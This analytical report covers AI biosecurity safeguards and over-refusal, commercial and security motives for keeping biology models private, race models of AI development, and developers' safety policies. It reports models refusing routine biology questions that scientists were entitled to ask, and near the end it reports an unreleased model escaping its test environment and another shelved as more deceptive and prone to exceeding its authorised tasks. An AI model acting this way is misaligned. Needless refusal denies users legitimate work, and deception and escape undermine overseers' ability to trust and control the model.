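A developer could still reasonably accept about 100 false positives for each harmful request it stops, if the harm might be a pandemic and each false positive delays a user by a few minutes. But the false positives would not fall evenly. There would be about one for every ten people if 9,999 false positives were spread across 100,000 users, but about ten per person if they all fell on 1,000 microbiologists.

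### Anthropic's August change

Claude Fable 5's original classifier blocked almost all biology requests. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that a narrower version had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests.

The company rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed content from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier.

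Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company also kept a safety margin, which means the classifier blocks requests that are very likely harmless. The update therefore helped patients, students and clinicians much more than it helped laboratory researchers.

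The 85% figure measures how often the classifier intervenes, and it does not show what happened to the risk. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no rate of missed requests. It also gave no absolute number of fallbacks. Two changes to the invented classifier show why the missed requests matter:

| Invented classifier | Harmful requests blocked, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked | Fall in total blocks |
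|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 9,999 | – |
| Fewer false positives, same detection | 99 | 1,500 | 84% |
| Fewer false positives, much worse detection | 50 | 1,500 | 85% |

The two updates reduce blocks by almost the same amount, but after one of them, half of the harmful requests get through. Harmful requests are so rare that missing half of them barely changes the total number of blocks.

SecureBio's November results for Opus 5.5 are better evidence about a safeguard because they cover both hazardous and harmless prompts. But BioTIER consists of single, direct questions in English, and it does not measure whether the answers are accurate or useful. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) likewise warns that refusal rates do not show what information remains in the answers users receive. Mahato found some experimental evidence that safeguards intervene selectively, but none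 that they reduce biological risk.

### Scientists' accounts

The published accounts from scientists are anecdotes. They show what kinds of work refusals interrupt, but not how common refusals are, because people who have trouble with a model are more likely to write about it than people who don't.

The most detailed example comes from Constantinides and Quick (2026), *Asking open models about molecular biology*. In September they asked several models to research a routine laboratory question: how a method removes human cells from clinical samples so that scientists can study the remaining microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered.

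Quick, a molecular biologist who knows the method well, graded Opus 5's answer at 75%. The open-weight models scored between 60% and 75% at the same "high" effort setting. Two of them reached 85% at their maximum setting, but Quick and Constantinides did not run Opus 5 at its maximum. The comparison cannot rank the models because it involved only one question and one grader, but it does show that a scientist refused by a leading model could get a good answer cheaply elsewhere. DeepSeek's best answer cost five cents, compared with $2.15 for Opus 5's.

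Constantinides and Quick also complain that Claude was erratic, refusing a basic question about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describes his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering as "one of frustration". *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes safeguards that restricted a question about vaccine design. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that some Fable users' sessions stopped partway through a task.

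Refusals also hinder people who test models for danger. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of its test questions in human pathology and molecular biology, so it had to correct the models' scores. Developers can solve this problem by giving trusted testers a version without the safeguards, which is much easier than giving one to every biologist.

### Whether researchers change supplier

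No one appears to have published a survey or count of biologists who have changed supplier because of refusals. Constantinides and Quick advise researchers in affected fields to find a backup model. This suggests that some will keep their usual model and send only refused tasks elsewhere, so counting cancelled subscriptions would miss them.

Switching models for a single task is easy. Constantinides and Quick reached all the models through one service and spent $4.59 on the comparison. Switching would be harder for a company that has approved only one supplier for confidential data, or for a laboratory that has built its software around one model. Price and quality also affect the choice, so a rise in biologists' use of open-weight models would not by itself show that refusals were the cause. AI companies and the services that route requests between models could look for clearer evidence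 by comparing biology traffic just before and after a change such as Anthropic's in August.

Marshall and colleagues argue that one developer's strict refusals offer little protection if a comparably capable model will answer. In mid-2026, SecureBio estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Strict safeguards on a leading model can therefore delay access to its newest abilities, but they offer much less protection on questions that older or open models already answer well. If a biologist takes such a question to an open-weight model on a private computer, the original developer loses a customer's request and can no longer see how the work develops.

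## When commercial value keeps models and methods private

Developers also withhold models to make money. A company that can design better drugs than its rivals may lose that advantage if it publishes its tools, so profit can favour secrecy even when nobody is worried about misuse. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which reason a developer has, because companies use much the same registration forms, licences and servers to protect revenue as they do to prevent misuse.

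### AlphaFold 3 without its code

Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 and its code in 2021. The model predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include many drugs. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a London company founded in 2021 to apply DeepMind's research to drug discovery. Demis Hassabis runs both companies. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024.

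The AlphaFold 3 paper came with pseudocode, which outlines the algorithms but cannot be run, and without the code or weights. Scientists could use the model on a free server for non-commercial work. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, users could make ten requests a day at first and 20 later, and had to choose small molecules from a fixed list. That was enough for a cell biologist studying one pair of proteins, but a researcher who needed 10,000 predictions to develop a new method would have waited 500 days, even at the higher limit. Meanwhile, Isomorphic was already using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs for itself and its pharmaceutical partners.

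Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, asked repeatedly for the code and never received it. Dunbrack told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, and did not get to review the revised version. Within a week of publication, Dunbrack and nine other scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, sent the journal a letter titled *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected that DeepMind had gained the prestige of a scientific publication for results that others could not reproduce. They pointed out that nobody could test the model on new drug-like molecules, although this was one of the paper's central claims, and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May.

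*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), saying that the journal sometimes accepts restrictions on code and considers many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". A later *Nature* editorial argued that private companies fund most of the world's research and leave much of it unpublished, so journals should work with them. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, replied that the journal was applying a double standard because it expects academics to share their code.

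DeepMind gave a commercial reason. In an interview quoted by ASBMB, Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice president, said the company wanted scientists to have access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, said that DeepMind and Isomorphic had consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, bioethics and AI safety. They had concluded that the model's benefits far outweighed the small added risk, which is a reason to release the model.

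The biosecurity explanation therefore came mostly from the journal. Bryce Johnson, who wrote the ASBMB article, found no statement from DeepMind that it had limited access for that reason. DeepMind had cited safety the year before, when it published AlphaMissense, a model that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases. It released the code but said in the paper that it was withholding parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses.

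### The academic release and the reproductions

After more than 500 people signed the protest letter, AlphaFold 3's developers promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. They released the code on 11 November 2024 (Goddard, 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*).

Anyone can download the code for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* for non-commercial use, but researchers have to apply for the weights. Applicants must give their name, country, organisation and its website. A guide from Boston University shows only one further question, about whether the applicant will share the weights with colleagues. The form has no questions about what the applicant is working on or how the organisation prevents misuse.

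AlphaFold 3's terms exclude companies and anyone doing research on their behalf. They also forbid everyone from using the model's predictions to train a similar model. Each copy of the weights contains a unique identifier, which could help Google trace a leak. The *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which cover DeepMind's model for interpreting DNA, similarly exclude commercial use and restrict the training of other models.

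Other groups had already begun to rebuild AlphaFold 3. BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* names two early alternatives, Chai-1 from Chai Discovery and a partial version from Ligo Biosciences. Later in 2024, a team at MIT released Boltz-1, which matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy and was free for companies as well as academics. Ouyang's *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* reports that the team built the model because AlphaFold 3 was closed to commercial users, and finished it in four months. The university did not have enough processors, so the team got help from the US Department of Energy and the drug company Genesis Therapeutics. The team's funders included a US defence programme that looks for medicines against emerging threats.

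AlQuraishi's laboratory took longer because it wanted to reproduce the original as exactly as possible. It released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025 with a consortium of academic and industrial partners. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that Woody Sherman, who chairs the consortium's executive committee, is also an executive at the drug company Psivant Therapeutics.

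DeepMind's licence shut out companies that strongly wanted a replacement and could help pay for one. As a result, anyone can now download models similar to AlphaFold 3 without registering. If DeepMind had wanted mainly to prevent misuse, excluding the whole drug industry would have been a poor way to do it. A developer with that aim would do better to admit low-risk companies after a simple check, because those companies would then have less reason to build an unrestricted copy.

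### Isomorphic's private models

Isomorphic has said much less about its newer models. In February 2026 it published a 27-page report on what its drug-design system, IsoDDE, can do. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* describes the results as impressive but with little explanation. IsoDDE predicted how tightly a drug binds to its target better than Boltz-2, the MIT team's next open model, and better than physics-based methods, which need much more computation.

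AlQuraishi compared the advance to an AlphaFold 4 but added that "we know nothing of the details". Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, said the company had no plans to reveal them. Outside scientists cannot tell whether the improvement came from better algorithms or from private data. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed to Isomorphic's efforts to obtain drug companies' unpublished protein structures. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, thinks other teams could achieve similar results with public data. The source of the improvement also matters for biosecurity, because controls on new data will achieve less if developers can make large advances without new data.

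Isomorphic's business gives it little reason to share its models. "We're not selling access to the models," Jaderberg said in November 2026, in remarks quoted by Nexithon Technologies' *Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (2026). Isomorphic designs drugs for itself and for partners that include Eli Lilly, Novartis, Johnson & Johnson and Merck. Most of the money in such deals usually comes late. The 20 largest drug companies signed AI deals worth up to $29.5 billion in 2025, according to a McKinsey estimate cited by Nexithon Technologies. They paid only about 2% upfront, or roughly $590 million, while 60–90% depended on clinical and commercial milestones. A company paid this way needs to stay ahead for years, and it gains little when outsiders use its model.

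Investors also have a financial interest in keeping methods private. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $2.1 billion of new funding in May, it described its approach as having "proprietary AI and data at the core". The announcement does not mention biosecurity. Six months later, Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised another $5 billion, partly to expand IsoDDE. Publishing the method would give competitors part of what those investors paid for.

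IsoDDE makes *Nature*'s defence of the AlphaFold 3 paper look stronger than it did in 2024. AlQuraishi's group could start rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the published pseudocode, but Isomorphic's report on IsoDDE gives other scientists no such starting point. If *Nature* had insisted on the code, DeepMind might have published a similar report on its own website instead. But within days of the protest, DeepMind promised to release the weights, so the journal might have got more by insisting.

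Companies that can't use AlphaFold 3 now have several free alternatives. In July 2026 the biotechnology company Aureka (2026) released OpenDDE, whose code licence allows commercial use, according to Toolome's *OpenDDE*. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes another fully open model, released in August with 717 new structures of proteins bound to small molecules. In October the University of Washington released an open model for designing proteins, according to UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026). However, a drug company that wants IsoDDE's capabilities has to partner with Isomorphic.

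### Delayed papers and embargoed data

A company can also keep an advantage by publishing late. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today. In those papers, Google scientists described the design behind modern language models.

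The scientists also said DeepMind had held back research in which Google's models performed worse, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* presents both as attempts to protect Google's position. That motive explains the first better than the second, since a paper on a rival's weaknesses would seem to help Google. DeepMind may have had other reasons, such as avoiding a public quarrel.

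DeepMind's fixed six-month delay for "strategic" generative AI papers suggests a commercial motive, because a dangerous finding does not become safe after six months. A security delay would more naturally last until someone had fixed the problem, as it did when Microsoft's team waited for DNA companies to update their screening software. But the six-month rule was not specific to biology, and seven people's accounts cannot establish how many papers DeepMind delayed. DeepMind has also continued to share biological models, including AlphaGenome, with non-commercial researchers.

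Data embargoes often protect contributors' chances of getting a patent. In many countries, inventors can lose the right to a patent if they make the invention public before applying. Scientists who contribute data to a shared collection may therefore want to keep others out until they have filed. One foundation in Carter and Butchello's case studies restricts access partly for this reason. Contributors no longer need such an embargo once they have applied for their patents and published their papers. If the foundation later uses the same passwords and agreements to prevent misuse, it will need a separate rule for when those controls end. Otherwise it might open hazardous data too early or keep harmless data closed for years.

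Selling to large companies first can also serve both safety and profit. OpenAI's first GPT-Rosalind customers were approved American businesses, which had money to spend and could supervise their own staff. EvolutionaryScale likewise offered its largest ESM3 models to selected customers first. Large companies may be the safest early users, but they are also the most profitable, so the order in which a developer admits customers is weak evidence of its motive.

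### Why companies give models away

Giving a model away can be profitable too. The developers of Boltz-1 formed a company called Boltz and kept releasing free models that businesses could use. By January 2026 more than 100,000 scientists were using them, according to *Science at the speed of inference*, an article by a16z, one of Boltz's investors. That month the company announced $28 million in funding and a partnership with Pfizer.

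In June, Boltz began charging for its first private models, one for finding small-molecule drugs and one for designing proteins. By November, six of the 20 largest drug companies were paying customers, and Boltz raised another $110 million. Nexithon Technologies interprets the free models as a way of finding customers. Jeremy Wohlwend, one of Boltz's founders, gave a different reason for giving them away in 2024, when he said the developers could learn how to improve the models from how companies used them. Both could be true, because a company that gives its software away learns who needs it and which improvements they would pay for.

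The same strategy gives Boltz a reason to be less open in future. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen*, which the team published before it had private models to sell, included a "commitment to open science". But drug companies will pay for Boltz's private models only while they are better than the free ones, so each new open model could reduce the company's sales. Boltz has reported a 50-fold increase in paid use since June but not its revenue, so outsiders can't yet judge how well the strategy works.

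Developers can compete with free software on price. *Boltz built its drug-discovery API ‘for agents as much as for people’* (Buntz, 2026) reports Corso's claim that the paid service costs no more than running the models oneself. Buntz tried it with a handful of compounds and got a quote of 2.5 cents per molecule. At that price, a small company might prefer the hosted service to a free download, and Boltz could then see and limit what its customers did. A cheap hosted service can therefore improve security even when the developer offers it only to make money.

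A company may also support open models to weaken a rival. Genesis Therapeutics and Recursion, which helped develop Boltz-2, both work on drugs. If structure prediction is free, they save money and Isomorphic loses an exclusive advantage. The Chinese company ByteDance has contributed another open model, Protenix. This doesn't prove that these companies set out to undercut Isomorphic, but they could benefit from free prediction software without selling their own.

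A company that lets its scientists publish may also find it easier to hire them. James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, who co-wrote the protest letter, said that many companies want *Nature*'s "stamp" of approval. A *Nature* paper can attract job applicants, customers and investors, which helps explain why DeepMind wanted to publish AlphaFold 3 there while keeping the code private.

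None of these motives gives a company a reason to check whether a model is dangerous. A developer that wants as many users as possible will see even a short registration form as an obstacle, because removing it will bring in more users.

### Telling security reasons from commercial ones

Companies rarely publish their internal discussions, but some evidence about their motives is public.

| Sign | Suggests a security reason | Suggests a commercial reason |
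|---|---|---|
| Who the developer excludes | People who cannot show who they are, why they need the model or how they will prevent misuse | Companies as a group, or likely competitors |
| What the licence says about competitors | Nothing beyond the rules for everyone else | Users may not build a competing model or product |
| Whether the developer publishes a risk assessment | Yes, and the risks it describes match the restrictions | No, or the assessment finds little risk |
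| When the restrictions end | When defences improve or the risk falls | When the developer files a patent, sells a better model or loses its lead |

The last sign is the hardest to interpret. If a rival publishes an equivalent model, the developer loses its commercial lead, but withholding the original also no longer prevents much harm. The developer might then lift its restrictions whether its motive was profit or safety. The sign is clearer when a model no longer gives its developer a commercial lead but would still be dangerous to release, for example when a company starts selling a better private model and opens the old one.

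AlphaFold 3's restrictions look mainly commercial. Google would exclude even a vaccine company with excellent security, but will consider any university researcher without asking about the project. Its ban on training similar models protects it from competitors but would do little to stop someone from using AlphaFold 3 itself to cause harm. DeepMind consulted experts on risk, but by Jumper's account their advice supported release. The original limit on small molecules could have prevented some misuse as well as protected Isomorphic. But DeepMind gave academics the full model six months later, so it evidently did not consider unrestricted inputs too dangerous to give them.

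The motive is harder to infer from the timing. DeepMind opened the model to academics after a public protest rather than after a new safety measure. The server still excluded commercial users in June 2026, when open models nearly matched AlphaFold 3 and Isomorphic had a better system. By then, neither safety nor commercial advantage gave Google much reason to keep excluding them. Google may still have seen some commercial value in AlphaFold 3, or it may not have reconsidered the terms.

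Security explains more of what OpenAI has done with GPT-Rosalind. The company accepts drug companies, asks applicants about their controls against misuse and publishes system cards. It also kept vetting applicants after it published prices, when admitting everyone might have brought in more revenue. Its ban on putting the model into products for outsiders could serve commercial or security purposes, since it stops customers from reselling the model and keeps unvetted people from using it.

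But OpenAI also benefits commercially from the restrictions. A company may pay more for a model that few others can use, and the first customers had access to it for several months before OpenAI published prices. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's reasons for rejecting applicants.

Whether a restriction costs the developer money also helps show why the developer imposed it. Anthropic's biology classifier frustrated paying customers, so it is hard to explain as a way of increasing sales. AlphaFold 3's ban on commercial use, by contrast, protected a sister company's business. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a company may accept lost sales to avoid a lawsuit or a new law, but it is harder to fake than a statement about safety.

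Keeping a model private for commercial reasons can still improve safety. Nobody can download IsoDDE and misuse it, whatever Isomorphic's reasons for not releasing it. But the motive helps predict what a company will do when its circumstances change. If it kept the model private to protect its lead, it may sell access or publish the weights as soon as that becomes more profitable, whereas a company worried about misuse should first check whether the danger has passed.

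Developers with both motives could make this easier to judge by separating their restrictions, as EvolutionaryScale in effect did when it loosened only the licence of its open ESM3 model. They could also state, when they release a model, the purpose of each restriction and what would have to change before they lifted it.

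## Whether competition makes developers less cautious

A company that keeps its methods secret to stay ahead of rivals might also cut safety testing or weaken safeguards for the same reason. In theory, competition could make developers either less or more cautious. AI companies have provided examples of both since 2025, but few concern biology.

### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. The model has five variables:

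| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | The number of teams |
| *c* | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and *μ* |
| *μ* | How much capability matters compared with risk-taking |
| *s* | A team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| *e* | Enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival, from 0 to 1 |

The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The teams don't care which team succeeds if *e* is 0, and think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

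Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it expects to gain *εse*/*μ*. But if it wins anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The expected cost is therefore *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

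*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

Let *μ* be 2 and *e* be 1. With two teams, *s* is 2/2, or 1, and there is no disaster. With five teams, *s* falls to 2/5 and the probability of disaster is 60%. A team gains the same advantage from cutting precautions in both cases, but with four rivals it is less likely to win and so less likely to cause the disaster itself.

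### When knowledge of rivals lowers safety

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their equations give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
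| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When every team knows the ranking, the leader can take precautions if the second team is far behind, but cuts them if the second team is close. In every case, the risk is lower when the teams are less hostile to each other.

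More rivals do not always increase the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the importance of capability (*μ*) is 5 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team seldom beats four others. When capability matters little and enmity is low, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private.

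These percentages are not forecasts, and the model fits biological AI only loosely. Developers release new AI systems every few months, so no single winner's precautions determine the outcome. With open weights, the least cautious release may matter most, as in the unilateralist's curse. In the model, a disaster also wipes out the winner's reward. A company whose AI helped someone start a pandemic might keep much of its revenue, so it could have less reason for caution than the teams in the model.

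Precautions also disadvantage a company in different ways. Testing takes time, as in the model, but a biology classifier mainly drives away customers, and leaving viral data out of a protein model may do the company very little harm. Competition is therefore likely to push companies to cut back on testing and classifiers more than on data exclusion.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, whereas real companies can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a newer model, in which there is a delay before a company's private advances produce profit and risk and become visible to rivals. This is closer to how AI companies work, since they often use an AI system internally before releasing it.

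There is also some experimental evidence that falling behind in such a race encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. But the participants were playing a game, without the lawyers, customers or safety staff who influence a company's decision.

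### Openness can make a race closer

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) argues that sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities could intensify competition around the arrival of advanced AI. A developer might then be unable to win while using any safety method that causes delay or limits performance. A possible explanation, based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, is that shared code helps the second team catch up, leaving the leader less room for precautions.

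Bostrom considers openness about safety measures and goals more clearly beneficial, and expects greater openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, so his argument is not a general case for secrecy. A developer that withholds a biological model's weights to keep its lead could still publish its risk assessment and describe its safeguards in general terms, which would help rivals become safer without helping them catch up.

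Secrecy may not preserve a lead for long either. The MIT team behind Boltz-1 took only four months to match AlphaFold 3.

### How competition can reward safety

Competition can reward caution if customers learn about unsafe practices and care about them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two developers that repeatedly choose whether to follow safety precautions. Ignoring precautions makes a developer faster, and developers share the market in proportion to their speed. But customers may find out and abandon an unsafe product, leaving its developer with nothing.

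Suppose, in a simplified single round, that an unsafe developer is twice as fast as its safe rival, so it gets two thirds of the market if nobody finds out and nothing if someone does. It would get half by being safe too. If the probability of discovery is *p*, its expected share is ⅔ × (1 − *p*), which is less than half when *p* is above 25%. Above that level, even a developer that cares only about sales does better by being safe, as long as the precautions cost little.

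Biology may not fit this model well, because customers notice some safety failures much more easily than others. Scientists notice when a classifier blocks their harmless questions, but they don't see the dangerous requests it lets through from other people. Customers may therefore reward weaker safeguards. Public tests such as SecureBio's BioTIER could help if customers, investors or governments act on the results.

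Companies also compete for staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract talent, and rivals copy them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people.

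This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is an anecdote from someone who benefits from Anthropic's reputation for safety. Amodei also accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is real. He sees a difficulty with his own strategy, because the leading company has the most influence over rivals' practices but also speeds up the whole field by leading.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

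Evidence about competition can concern a company's motives, its behaviour, or what happens to its safeguards. The clearest evidence of motive comes from the companies' own safety policies.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires before releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. When it updated the framework in April 2025, OpenAI said that it "may adjust" these requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

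Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to affect its decisions, but not that it has relaxed any safeguard. One safety argument for the clause is that a rival's release lowers the marginal risk of OpenAI's own. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the risk had changed, while losing customers to that rival.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 text as the current framework. But the company was already rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the clause may change.

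Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped the commitment in its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

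Anthropic itself said that competition influenced its policy, which is strong evidence because the admission was unflattering. The company gave another reason in the new policy, which is that fixed lists of required controls had proved too rigid.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, defends the change by arguing that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

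An appendix then makes some commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary |
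| A competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment closely resembles the race model, in which a large lead lets a team take precautions. But the first two commitments apply only to models that can largely automate AI research. The third could cover biology, and under it, competition would raise Anthropic's standards.

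Anthropic's main biological safeguards do not depend on what its rivals do. It plans to maintain or improve its current classifiers, access controls and security for models that could help people with basic technical training produce known biological weapons. It expects this to meet the standard it recommends for the industry, but does not guarantee that it will.

Anthropic promises less than it recommends for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. It recommends that developers protect such models against even well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to the fourth level on a scale developed by RAND. It promises only to apply protections at least as strong as today's to more kinds of use, and to share advice on early detection with policymakers. Since Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to its recommendations for the whole industry,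 this gap is the clearest sign in either company's policy that competition affects biological safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can pause in any circumstances, including those where it has not promised to. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models are similarly dangerous, it must explain the comparison, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees its public mission, must approve the risk report. These requirements are a stronger check than any in OpenAI's clause, though both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

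### Shorter testing and open-weight rivals

The evidence about testing time is weaker. The Decoder's coverage of OpenAI's 2025 framework cited earlier reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If those reports are accurate, OpenAI's behaviour changed, and racing to release models is an obvious explanation. But OpenAI had also introduced automated tests, which can do the same work faster, and experienced staff may need less time. A shorter review is less cautious only if it misses more problems. The reports also concern OpenAI's models in general, not tests of biological risk in particular.

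OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 is a more concrete case. OpenAI had kept its best language models closed for years, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were attracting users with strong open-weight models, so competition probably affected the decision to publish. It is less clear that competition made OpenAI careless about biology. Other open models were about as capable as gpt-oss-120b, and none of those in the BioTIER study refused more of the hazardous prompts than it did, so publishing it probably added little risk. Rivals' open models increased the commercial pressure to publish and also reduced the added risk of doing so, which makes these two reasons for the release very hard to separate.

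Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that by December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Amodei gives a longer estimate, but he compares leading US companies with Chinese models, not closed models with open-weight ones. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he writes that the US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead.

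When a developer has only a short lead over open models, each week of delay uses up a larger share of it. A six-week delay takes up almost half of a three-month lead. The size of the lead shows how close the competition is, but it does not show whether any developer has become less careful. Scores on general benchmarks also do not show that an open model is equally close in biology.

### Delays and a cancelled release

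Competition does not always override caution at leading companies. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled its planned October release, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

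This was costly, but customers would also have disliked the problem, because a business does not want an agent that deceives it. A model that obeys users perfectly and also answers dangerous biology questions would be a harder test of a developer's caution, because more customers might see it as an improvement. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers did not wait long for a successor.

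Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its restricted test environment. The pause shows that an alarming incident can outweigh competitive pressure, but not that OpenAI would have paused without one. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, which suggests he thought pausing alone would put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points out that OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. That shortage may have reduced what OpenAI lost by slowing down.

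Anthropic's delay in training its next model is better evidence of voluntary restraint. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had postponed training by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said no incident had prompted the decision.

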